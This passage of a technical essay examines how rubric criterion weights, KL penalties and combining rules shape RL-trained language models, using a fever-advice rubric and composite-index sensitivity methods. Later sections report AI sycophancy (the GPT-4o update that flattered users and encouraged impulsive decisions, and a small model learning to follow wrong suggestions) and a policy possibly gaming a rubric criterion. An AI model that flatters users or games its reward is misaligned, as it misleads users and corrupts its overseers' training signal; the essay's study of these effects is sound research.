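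They also increase the effect of the judge's errors on the reward. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. A response that meets all five criteria in a group would get credit for the group only 59% of the time. With a gate on C1, a good answer would lose its entire reward one time in ten. A gate therefore needs a criterion that the judge grades very reliably, such as whether the response tells the parent to seek care now, rather than one like "Communicates with appropriate urgency".

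With one verdict per group, the judge doesn't have to rule on 30 criteria separately, but each ruling is harder, and the paper did not measure the effect of this. An overall rating covers all the criteria in a single judgment. It gave the most consistent results across the three medical runs, but it hides how much each criterion counted. A developer who uses an overall rating can still have the judge rule on the separate criteria for a sample of responses and compare those verdicts with the ratings.

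Da Silva Vieira and colleagues suggest testing any rule on a balanced case and a lopsided one with the same average. For a rubric, responses like A and B are a better test because the correct ranking is known. If an expert prefers A but the rule scores B higher, the rule is unsuitable, even if it limits compensation well in general. For the fever rubric, a gate on C1 passes this test, but ProRubric-style grouping fails it. The gate provides almost no training signal while the policy rarely mentions a doctor, so a developer could start with a weighted sum in which C1 outweighs everything else, then add the gate once most groups contain at least one response that passes it.

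## Testing whether scores and rankings depend on the weights

Building a rubric reward involves choosing which criteria to include, whether to rescale them, how to weight and combine them, and which judge to use. A developer could reasonably have chosen differently, so it is worth testing before training how much the results depend on these choices. This takes little compute, because the developer can rescore stored verdicts thousands of times without calling a language model.

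Index auditors use a method that *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed for composite indices. Uncertainty analysis measures how far the scores and ranks move when the choices made in building the index, such as its weights, change. Sensitivity analysis measures how much of that movement comes from each choice.

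In the fever rubric, suppose we draw the weight of C1 uniformly from between 4 and 6 and keep the other weights at 2, 1, 1 and 1. Response A only sends the parent to a doctor, while response B does everything else. They tie when C1 has a weight of 5, so A beats B in half the draws. In the group of four, the response that meets every criterion always comes first, and the one that only mentions fluids and reassures the parent always comes last. The uncertainty therefore affects only the order of A and B, which determines whether the rubric favors sending the parent to a doctor over meeting all the other criteria.

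### The procedure

The full test varies every uncertain choice:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt and store the verdict on every criterion.
2. List the uncertain choices and the options for each that someone could defend.
3. Pick one option for each choice at random, then rescore and rank the responses.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times.
5. For each response, report the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks. For each pair of responses, report how often one beats the other.

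For the fever rubric, the list might look like this:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Criteria | keep all five, or leave out one of C2 to C5 |
| Scaling | use the verdicts as they are, or standardize them within the group |
| Weights | draw each one from within 20% of its stated value |
| Combining rule | a weighted sum, with or without a gate on C1 |
| Judge | the judge used in training, or a second model |

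Only the last choice needs extra calls to a model, and the second judge has to rule on each response only once.

The results depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the weights. If the weight of C1 varied between 6 and 8 instead of between 4 and 6, A would beat B every time. The ranges should therefore reflect real disagreement, such as the spread of weights that several physicians would give.

A common summary is the average rank shift. For *M* countries or responses, it is

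$$\bar R=\frac1M\sum_{c=1}^{M}\left|\text{rank}_{\text{ref}}(c)-\text{rank}(c)\right|$$

where the reference ranking is the one that the original choices produce. The formula gives one value per draw, so the auditor can report both its average and its spread.

Changing one weight at a time is simpler but can miss reversals. Suppose the weight of C1 is 6, so that A beats B by 6 points to 5, and every weight is uncertain by 15%. A stays ahead if only C1's weight falls to 5.1, or if only one of the other weights rises. But if C1's weight falls to 5.1 while the other four rise to a total of 5.75, B wins. When all five weights vary independently and uniformly within their ranges, B wins in about 3% of draws.

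### Which choices cause the movement

Let *Y* be the result of interest, such as a country's rank or the average rank shift, and let *X<sub>i</sub>* be one of the uncertain choices. The first-order sensitivity index is the share of the variance in *Y* that *X<sub>i</sub>* explains by itself:

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

This is the formula for the correlation ratio, applied to a choice instead of an indicator. The total index also includes every interaction between that choice and the others. If *X*<sub>∼*i*</sub> stands for all the choices except *X<sub>i</sub>*, it is

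$$S_{Ti}=\frac{\operatorname{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every choice except *X<sub>i</sub>* is fixed. If the choices are independent and a choice's total index is zero, the developer can fix that choice at any value in its range without affecting the result.

The fever rubric gives a small example with two uncertain choices. The weight of C1 is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6, and the combining rule is equally likely to be a plain weighted sum or one with a gate on C1. Let *Y* be 1 if A beats B and 0 if it doesn't:

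| Rule | Weight of C1 below 5 | Weight of C1 above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 1 |
| Gate on C1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of *Y* is 3/4 and its variance is 3/16. The average is 1/2 when the weight is below 5 and 1 when it is above 5. The variance of those two averages is 1/16, a third of the total variance, so the weight's first-order index is 1/3. The rule's first-order index is also 1/3, by the same calculation. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the weight and the rule, because the weight matters only when there is no gate. Each choice therefore has a total index of 2/3.

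Estimating both kinds of index takes *n*(*k* + 2) rescorings, where *k* is the number of choices and *n* is usually in the hundreds or thousands. Five choices and an *n* of 1,000 would take 7,000 rescorings.

The OECD handbook applied the method to the Technology Achievement Index. In the first analysis, each run picked a scaling method, a weighting method, one of 20 experts to supply the weights and one of three combining rules, and it could also leave out an indicator. The 23 countries moved by almost three places on average. The leaders and laggards moved least and the countries in the middle moved most. A second analysis, of 72 countries, kept the weighted sum throughout. The table shows how much each choice contributed to the variance of the average rank shift:

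| Choice | First-order, rule varies | Total, rule varies | First-order, weighted sum only | Total, weighted sum only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining rule | 0.25 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Weighting method | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Choice of expert | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Scaling method | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the first analysis, the weighting method appears to contribute almost nothing by itself, but its total index is 0.33 because its effect depends on the expert and the combining rule. The Netherlands, for example, did well under the geometric mean with weights that experts set by dividing up points, and badly under Condorcet's method with weights from Saaty's pairwise comparisons.

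Rankings were much more stable in the second analysis. The handbook concludes that an index is unlikely to be robust if its builders disagree about the combining rule, and advises them to agree on one first. That seems right for rubrics too, since the reasons for a gate on seeking care are medical, and random draws cannot settle whether to use one.

### What audits of real indices find

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) ranks economies by innovation every year, most recently in its *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has audited the index for many years. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) rescored the 2025 edition's 139 economies 5,000 times.

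The index averages an input score with five parts and an output score with two. In each run, the auditors drew a weight of 10% to 30% for each input part and 40% to 60% for each output part. They also switched between arithmetic and geometric means for combining scores, and either estimated missing data in one of two ways or left the gaps alone.

The 90% range of ranks was less than ten places wide for 85 of the 139 economies, and 73% of all economies had a published rank fewer than three places from their median rank. Seven economies, all ranked 62nd or lower, had ranges more than 20 places wide. Brunei, ranked 88th, had the widest range, at 33 places. Every economy's published rank fell within its range, but this is weak evidence for the official weights because the auditors centred the random weights on the official ones.

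Missing data caused many of the largest shifts in rank. Until 2016, more than 40 economies had rank ranges over 20 places wide. That number fell after WIPO began to require data on at least 66% of the indicators in both the input and output scores. In a rubric, an unreliable judge could cause similar instability.

The auditors also flagged a new indicator, the share of young people in the population. It has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index, and they warn that such negative correlations make the ranking more sensitive to the weights. They recommend reporting it as context instead of counting it in the score. In a rubric, a criterion for brevity may conflict with the others in the same way, so its weight needs particular attention. But removing the criterion would be a poor remedy, because the reward would then no longer favor short answers.

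Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) report larger changes in rank in *Global Index on Responsible AI*. Their index ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI, with 60% of the weight on government policy, 30% on enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 10% on civil society involvement. They compared the official ranking with 47 versions that used different scaling methods, weights and combining rules. Changing the scaling had little effect, but equal weights moved some countries many places. Geometric means had the largest effect, especially with equal weights, partly because many countries scored zero on some indicators.

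Norway stayed first and the last country stayed last, but ranks in the middle were less stable. South Africa ranks 77th, with a published range of 48th to 79th, and China ranks 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd. These ranges understate the uncertainty because they cover only the 15 versions that use linear scaling and arithmetic means, and they leave out each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that the ranges match the method they chose. They fairly show the effect of the weights and scaling once the combining rule is settled, but a reader who doubts that rule would need the wider ranges. Even among the linear versions, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

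By contrast, leaving out any one indicator hardly changed the ranking. Removing the most influential one, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by a combined 34 places, an average rank shift of 0.25.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods on their ten invented countries. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives to the simple average had a rank correlation with it of 0.88 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The other three included the two methods that took their weights from the data, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.56. The two countries with extreme profiles moved most, one worst on both environmental indicators and the other worst on all three social ones. Their ranks ranged from 1 to 10 and from 2.5 to 10 across all the methods, but only from 6 to 10 and from 5 to 10 without the two data-driven ones.

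In the same comparison, the PROMETHEE method had a correlation of only 0.75 with the simple average, but 0.90 with a weighted sum that used the same weights as PROMETHEE. Much of the apparent effect of the combining rule therefore came from the weights, so it helps to separate the two.

A and B have lopsided profiles like those of the two extreme countries, so a high average correlation would not show that their order is stable. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten still gives a rank correlation of 0.99. A developer should look at the pairs that change order as well as the average correlation.

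### When only the order of the weights is known

Experts may agree that one criterion matters more than another without agreeing on how much more. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using the Global AI Index, the media company Tortoise's ranking of 62 countries on seven criteria. The weights run from 0.04 for government strategy to 0.26 for research. Canada and South Korea, ranked fifth and sixth, swapped places when the weight of infrastructure was raised from 0.11 to 0.12 and that of the operating environment was lowered from 0.06 to 0.05.

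Campello and colleagues drew many sets of random weights and counted how often each country beat each other country. If country *i* beats country *k* in *C<sub>ik</sub>* of *N* draws, its winning share is

$$c_{ik}=\frac{C_{ik}}{N}$$

A share above 0.5 puts country *i* ahead of country *k*, and a voting rule resolves any cycles. When the weights were completely random, the United Kingdom fell from fourth to seventh. When the weights were random but kept Tortoise's order of importance, the United States, China, Singapore and the United Kingdom stayed in the top four, Switzerland rose from ninth to sixth, and South Korea fell from sixth to ninth.

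They call the new rankings more robust because these rankings are closer, on average, to the rankings from the individual draws. The new rankings are closer largely by construction, since they summarize those draws. The winning shares are more informative because they show which comparisons the order of importance does not settle.

For the fever rubric, suppose physicians agree only that C1 matters most, C2 comes next and the other three matter less. One way to draw such weights is to cut a stick at four random points, then give the longest piece to C1, the second longest to C2 and the rest to the others. A beats B only if the longest piece is more than half the stick, which happens in 5/16 of draws, or about 31%. Another way is to draw five numbers independently between 0 and 1 and assign them in the same order. A then beats B in only 1/24 of draws, or about 4%. Both methods respect the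 physicians' order and neither seems to favour any response. The share of draws a response wins therefore depends on how the weights are drawn, and it is not the probability that the response is better.

Another test, which needs no random draws, goes through the criteria from most to least important and compares running counts of how many each response has met. Under a weighted sum, one response scores at least as high as another for every set of weights in that order only if its count is never lower. A leads B by 1 to 0 after C1, ties at 1 to 1 after C2 and trails by 1 to 2 after C3, so the order alone cannot decide between them. If the physicians also specified that C1 outweighs the other four criteria together, A would win in every draw.

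### Comparing responses within a group

An index auditor tracks each country's rank among all countries, but a developer using GRPO should rank each response only against the others in its prompt's group.

Many comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. Adeleke and colleagues point out that methodological choices cannot change the order of two countries if one is ahead on every part of the index. Similarly, a response that meets every criterion another meets, and at least one more, cannot rank behind it under a weighted sum with positive weights. This settles the order in four of the six pairs in the group of four. The weights can still affect the order of A and B, and of A and the response that only mentions fluids and reassures the parent.

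Ranks are also less useful here than advantages, which determine the update. The table shows the advantages in the group of four for three weights of C1:

| Weight of C1 | A: doctor only | B: everything but the doctor | Meets all five | Fluids and reassurance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.39 | 0.00 | +1.57 | −1.18 |
| 5 | −0.17 | −0.17 | +1.57 | −1.22 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.31 | +1.54 | −1.23 |

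A and B swap places in the ranking, but advantages differ from those in the middle row by only about 0.1 on average. Training mainly reinforces the complete response whichever weight the developer chooses.

The result is very different in a group of eight with four responses like A and four like B. At a weight of 5, every advantage is zero. At 5.01, A scores 0.5005 and B scores 0.4995, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this gap of 0.001 into advantages of +1 for A and −1 for B. At 4.99, the signs reverse. An index auditor could reasonably call such scores a tie, but GRPO would push the policy towards one kind of response as strongly as if the gap were large.

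For each group, a developer can therefore record the average change in advantage, how often any response's advantage changes sign and how often the top response changes. Averaging these figures over groups shows how much the training signal depends on the uncertain choices. The developer can compute the sensitivity indices in the same way, using the average change in advantage as *Y*.

Pairs of responses that often change order are good ones to show an expert, as in conjoint analysis. If the expert prefers A to B, the developer can discard every draw of the weights in which C1 does not outweigh the other four criteria combined, then repeat the test. If the expert sees no real difference between two responses, the developer could round their rewards to the same value so that GRPO does not magnify the gap.

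### Why a stable result can change during training

The stored responses contain only what the policy already writes. If only one response in a thousand resembles B, a test on a few thousand responses will contain hardly any comparisons like A against B, and the rewards may look stable under almost any weights. But if responses like B score well, training makes both them and the comparisons that depend on the weights more common.

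Rankings may also be stable at first because the criteria are positively correlated. The case for equal weights relies on this correlation. If a policy learns to meet the easy criteria without the hard ones, the correlation weakens and the rankings may start to depend on the weights.

A ranking can also be stable and wrong if the rubric omits something important, such as the danger of giving aspirin to the baby. Varying the criteria helps only if one of the criteria tried covers what the rubric omits.

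A developer can make the test more demanding by adding responses that the policy does not yet write. For each major criterion, these should include one response that meets only that criterion and one that meets all the others but not that one, as A and B do for C1. The developer should also repeat the test on fresh responses as training proceeds. The test still measures only how the reward ranks a given set of responses. To find out how different weights change the policy, the developer has to train it with each set of weights.

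## Finding out how the weights change the trained model

How often the trained policy writes responses like A depends on the weights, the strength of the KL penalty, what the policy could do before training, and how long training lasts.

### What a weight does at the end of training

The simplest case is training that runs until the policy can't improve any further. Let π<sub>0</sub> be the starting policy. With a KL penalty of strength β, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

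$$J(\pi)=\operatorname{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

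$$J(\pi)=\beta\left[\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\right]$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no policy does better than π\*.

Now let the reward be a weighted sum, and let *a<sub>i</sub>* be criterion *i*'s share of the total weight. Differentiating the logarithm of π\* gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi^*(y)}{\partial a_i}=\frac{s_i(y)-\operatorname{E}[s_i]}{\beta}$$

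Multiplying by the verdict on another criterion, *s<sub>j</sub>*, and averaging over the trained policy's responses gives the effect of one criterion's weight on another's pass rate:

$$\frac{\partial \operatorname{E}[s_j]}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_i,s_j)}{\beta}$$

If the other shares stay fixed, putting more weight on a criterion never lowers its own pass rate, because a criterion's covariance with itself is its variance, which can't be negative. The extra weight also raises the pass rates of criteria that responses tend to meet along with it, and lowers the pass rates of criteria they tend to fail when they meet it. The formula also applies to properties outside the rubric, such as length or a held-out criterion.

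For example, suppose the policy can write only A, which sends the parent to a doctor, and B, which does everything else. It starts by writing A 20% of the time. The odds of A at the end of training are 0.25 × *e*<sup>(*r<sub>A</sub>* − *r<sub>B</sub>*)/β</sup>, which gives:

| Weight of C1 | Reward of A minus reward of B | Share of A at β = 0.1 | Share of A at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.111 | 8% | almost 0% |
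| 5 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | +0.091 | 38% | almost 100% |

The covariance formula gives a good approximation when β is 0.1. At a weight of 5, the variance of C1's verdict is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Raising the weight to 6 increases A's relative reward by 0.091. The predicted rise is therefore 0.091 × 0.16/0.1, or about 15 points, compared with an exact rise of 18. At β = 0.01, the formula predicts an impossible rise of 145 points, so the covariance indicates only the direction of the change.

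### Why weak penalties turn weights into switches

A second way to see the effect of β is to ask how far the weight of C1 must move to take A from 10% of responses to 90%:

| β | Weight at which A reaches 10% | Weight at which A reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.25 | 10.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.92 | 5.37 |
| 0.001 | 4.99 | 5.04 |

At β = 0.1, the policy changes gradually as the weight changes. At β = 0.001, it changes abruptly when the weight crosses 5, and any two weights on the same side of 5 produce nearly the same policy.

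Most published penalties are weak by this standard. Guo and colleagues used 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes 0.04 as a strong penalty in mathematics training, and reports that it delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy.

GRPO makes the switch even sharper because it divides rewards by their standard deviation σ. The formula for the best policy then holds approximately with βσ in place of β. In the group of four responses from the first section, σ is about 0.29, so a β of 0.01 acts like 0.003. If the policy writes only A and B, a weight of 5.01 acts like a weight of 6, as in the earlier group of eight, and the policy ends up writing A nearly 100% of the time even at β = 0.1.

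The formula also predicts that responses with equal rewards keep their starting proportions, which is why A stays at 20% when the weight is 5. Real networks may not preserve these proportions. Dymetman trained a tiny model to write three-token sequences whose first and last tokens match. Nine sequences qualify, but each token could depend only on the one before it, so the model could not reproduce the ideal mixture. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. Leaving two kinds of response tied may therefore not produce a stable mixture of both.

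### Which trade-offs weights can reach

When the penalty is weak, the trained policy concentrates on whichever response scores highest, so changing the weights can only produce responses that score highest under some set of weights.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the developer can make a response win by putting nearly all the weight on the criteria it meets, unless another response meets all of those criteria and at least one more. If the policy can write nothing better than A and B, training can end at either one, depending on the weights. Once the policy can also write a response that meets all five criteria, choosing a weight of 4 or 6 for C1 no longer affects where training ends.

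Graded scores are more restrictive. Suppose one answer scores 1 for completeness and 0 for brevity, a second scores 0 and 1, and a balanced answer scores 0.4 on both. Whatever the weights, the balanced answer gets 0.4 and one of the others gets at least 0.5, so no weighted sum can make the balanced answer win, although a geometric mean would. If the balanced answer scored 0.6 on both, it would win under a weighted sum whenever the weight on completeness was between 40% and 60%.

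An average over many prompts can still change smoothly even though the policy's answer to each prompt changes abruptly. If two kinds of answer earn equal reward at a different weight for each prompt, raising the weight switches the answers to a few prompts at a time. A developer who plots only the average would miss these abrupt changes.

### What the policy learns first

Training often stops long before the policy reaches its optimum, so the order of learning matters too. Suppose the policy meets each criterion independently, with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and has one adjustable parameter per criterion, the log-odds θ<sub>*i*</sub> = log(*p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)). The expected reward is the sum of *a<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>*, so without a penalty its gradient is

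$$\frac{\partial \operatorname{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_i}=a_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

If the policy mentions a doctor in 2% of responses, the gradient for C1 is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0098. If it meets each of the other criteria half the time, the gradients are 0.05 for warning signs and 0.025 for each of the three minor criteria. Training initially pushes mentions of fluids about two and a half times as hard as advice to see a doctor, even though C1 has five times the weight of the fluids criterion.

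Following these gradients over time gives the pass rates below. The time unit is arbitrary (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate):

| Time | C1: seek care now | C2: warning signs | C3 to C5, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 4% | 87% | 75% |
| 100 | 19% | 94% | 87% |
| 150 | 93% | 96% | 91% |

A run stopped at 50 would produce a policy that gives warning signs and thermometer instructions but hardly ever mentions a doctor. By 150 this problem has almost disappeared.

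Doubling the weight of C1 to 10 would cut the time to reach a 50% pass rate from 114 to 85. Starting from a pass rate of 10% instead of 2% would cut it to 27. A developer could therefore gain more by first fine-tuning the policy on some responses that recommend a doctor than by raising the weight.

When criteria are independent like this, the weights have little effect on the trained model unless the penalty is strong. At the optimum, the log-odds of meeting criterion *i* are the starting log-odds plus *a<sub>i</sub>*/β. At β = 0.04, the policy meets C1 in almost every response whether its weight is 4 or 6, and the pass rate of each minor criterion changes only from 94% to 91%.

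In practice, the same network learns all the criteria, so learning one can help or hinder another, and GRPO's scaling changes how fast each is learned. The calculation is therefore useful for estimating which criteria a policy is likely to learn late, but not how many steps it will need.

### Training runs that changed the weights

In most published comparisons, moderate changes in weight have little effect on the trained model. *RUBAS*, a method for making tool-using agents safer, scores four dimensions: tool choice, the arguments passed to the tools, the final response and helpfulness. The weights depend on the kind of request. For harmful requests, tool choice has a weight of 3, the final response 2.5, arguments 0.5 and helpfulness 0. For harmless ones, helpfulness has a weight of 3 and the others 0.5 each.

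The researchers compared fixed weights with weights that a language model wrote for each request. Across three models, the fixed weights changed the safety score by between +0.1 and +3.0 points, and utility, which here means accuracy in calling functions, by between −1.0 and +0.8 points. They then removed one dimension at a time when training Qwen3-8B, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero:

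| Dimension removed | Safety score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Final response | 72.1 | nearly unchanged |
| Choice of tools | 78.4 | nearly unchanged |
| Arguments | 90.3 | 75.7 |
| Helpfulness | slightly higher | 77.4 |

Removing a dimension usually had a much larger effect than changing how the weights were set. Removing the safety of arguments dimension unexpectedly raised the measured safety score, possibly because this dimension encourages the agent to complete tool calls, and an agent that completes fewer calls has fewer chances to do harm. The researchers ran extra seeds only when a model broke down during training, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

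Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write its own rubric before answering. One part of the reward checks the answer against a reference rubric, another checks it against the model's own rubric, and a third checks the format. They varied the ratio between the first two and averaged the results on three tests of instruction following:

| Weight on reference rubric : weight on own rubric | Average score |
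|---|---|
| Reference rubric only | 56.81 |
| 5 : 3 | 57.10 |
| 1 : 1 | 57.13 |
| 3 : 5 | 57.88 |
| Own rubric only | 57.17 |

Giving strict requirements twice the weight of general principles, instead of equal weight, raised a two-benchmark average from 44.60 to 45.22. All five averages lie within 1.1 points of each other. They also come from single runs without error bars, and the runs used no KL penalty.

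The model's own rubrics changed more than its answers did. When another model used these rubrics to judge responses on a separate benchmark, its accuracy was 73.6% with rubrics from the model trained on the mixed reward and 68.1% with rubrics from the model trained on the own-rubric reward alone. Removing the part of the format reward that encouraged about ten criteria per rubric shrank the average rubric on one set of open-ended tasks from 8.3 criteria to 4.5 and lowered the score on those tasks from 50.1 to 45.6. Scores on the two tests of explicit instructions each moved by only about a point, in opposite directions, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have concluded that this part of the reward was unnecessary.

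Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance labels from their criteria raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels brought no benefit. Keeping only the essential criteria, which gives the others zero weight, lowered the score to 34.9%. Tripling the weight of critical criteria had little effect in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, and moderate cuts to the length weight also had little effect in the GDPO experiments.

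Changing the weights during training has had mixed results. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises both the wording and the weights of its criteria as the policy learns. Freezing both lowered scores by 3.2 points on the hard version of HealthBench and by 4.4 points on a benchmark of dental X-rays. However, *Rubric Dropout* tested a method called POW3R, which moves weight towards the criteria that currently separate responses best. On prompts unlike those in training, POW3R did worse than the ordinary reward at every checkpoint the researchers compared. They suggest that a criterion may separate responses well because the policy is learning to game it. The gradient calculation is another reason for caution, since criteria with high variance already influence the gradient most.

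### Weights that clearly changed behaviour

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found much larger effects. They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them. For each of three open models, they fitted starting weights to that model's own rankings of responses. They then changed a few weights, selected the highest-scoring candidate response for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the selected responses. The prompts, candidates and training procedure stayed the same, so only the weights differed.

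Moving weight from liberal to conservative arguments shifted all three models' political lean, even on topics absent from training. The range of this shift was comparable to the differences between existing commercial and open models. More weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. The two adjustments were largely independent, although more weight on helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal.

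The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings included a positive weight for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, even though the constitution discourages it. To measure sycophancy, Gaebler and colleagues asked models to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. Penalizing sycophancy in the reward greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models.

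The choice of criteria probably explains much of the contrast with the earlier studies. Liberal and conservative arguments compete for space in an answer, and the helpfulness test used only prompts for which the more helpful of two responses was also the less safe. In the runs by Yu and colleagues, both rubrics described the same request, so an answer that satisfied one would often satisfy the other. Moving weight between correlated criteria changes little, as with the indicators of the Human Development Index.

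Gaebler and colleagues also selected from a fixed pool of candidates, so their models could not discover new ways to raise the score. They point out that reinforcement learning may behave differently.

### How added signals made GPT-4o sycophantic

The best-known case of reward weights going wrong involved both new and old signals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

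OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that their relative weighting "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

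In the fever rubric, two new signals that seem harmless separately can together change which answer wins. Suppose C1 has a weight of 6.5, so A beats B by 6.5 points to 5. A developer is considering two new signals, each worth 1 point, and B earns both because parents like reassuring answers. With either signal alone, A still wins by 6.5 to 6. With both, B wins by 7 to 6.5, even though the weight of C1 is unchanged. If the KL penalty is weak, the policy could then switch from A to B, and testing each signal separately would not reveal the problem.

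OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It is not a controlled experiment, and the company did not publish the weights or the results of training without the new signal. The explanation does show that the usual checks missed the change. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the model.

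A small experiment shows that sycophancy can grow even when the reward doesn't include users' approval. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a 0.5B model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer. In the final test, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in one of three runs when half the training suggestions had been right, in two of three when 75% or 90% had been right, and in none when only 10% or 25% had been right.

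They explain the result with an identity from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let ω(*y*) be the factor by which one update multiplies the probability of response *y*. The change in the average of any fixed property *h* of responses is then

$$\Delta\operatorname{E}[h]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,h)$$

This equation is the step-by-step counterpart of the covariance formula above, and it needs no assumption about the penalty or about training reaching an optimum. Its estimates matched the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.016. It accounts for a change between two checkpoints but cannot forecast a whole run, because the covariances change as the policy changes.

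### When to expect a large effect

These results fit the calculations reasonably well, but no study has tested the calculations directly on a full rubric. A moderate change in weight will probably have little effect if the policy can meet all the criteria at once, if the criteria measure much the same thing, or if nearly every response already gets the same verdict.

Changing the weights is likely to have a large effect when criteria compete and the change takes the weights past a tie. Adding or removing a signal is more likely to do this than adjusting an existing weight by a fifth. The length of the run also matters, because weights that lead to the same policy after 1,000 steps can lead to quite different policies after 100.

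The earlier test on stored responses can reveal such ties before retraining. If the new weights change the top response for only 1% of prompts, they will probably make little difference at first. If they change it for 20%, those prompts are worth studying. The covariance between each criterion and any held-out measure across the responses to each prompt also suggests which way that measure will move.

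### A small retraining test

For a set of rubrics like the fever example, training the policy at four settings of one weight is enough to separate the main possibilities:

| Weight of the most important criterion | Its share of the total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | checks that the test can detect the criterion's effect |
| 4 | 44% | lies just below the tie |
| 6 | 55% | lies just above the tie |
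| 10 | 67% | checks whether extra weight still helps |

With thousands of rubrics, the developer can reuse the tags from the earlier balance check and scale the weights of all criteria that share a tag. Everything else should stay fixed, including the prompts, their order, the judge and the number of steps. If the real training reward will include other signals, at least one setting should include all of them.

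Five seeds per setting would be a reasonable minimum. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two settings is about ±2.3 points with three seeds each and ±1.5 points with five. Differences of less than a point, like those between the ratios that Yu and colleagues tried, would be undetectable with either number of seeds. Using the same five seeds in every setting may narrow the interval by removing some of the shared variation.

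The developer should also look at each run separately, because an average can hide a switch in behavior that happens in only some runs. If a bad outcome occurs in one run out of three, as in one of the conditions that Soubki and colleagues tested, a developer who trains with three seeds will miss it 30% of the time, and one who trains with five will miss it 13% of the time.

Total reward is a poor measure for this test because its meaning changes with the weights. Better measures are the pass rate on each criterion, results on held-out criteria, answer length, and comparisons between answers by judges who don't see the rubric. The developer should report these separately for prompts where the criteria compete, because an average over all prompts could hide the effect. Taking these measures at several checkpoints also shows whether a weight changes the final policy or only how fast training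 reaches it.

Four settings with five seeds each make 20 runs. A run of *RUBAS* on an 8B model took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs, and one by Yu and colleagues took about 16 hours, so the full test would occupy eight GPUs for about three to 13 days. Selecting candidates and fine-tuning on them, as Gaebler and colleagues did, is a faster first screen, since fine-tuning took about an hour in the *RUBAS* experiments. It can rule out weights that already select bad answers, but it can't show whether the policy would find new ones in a full run.

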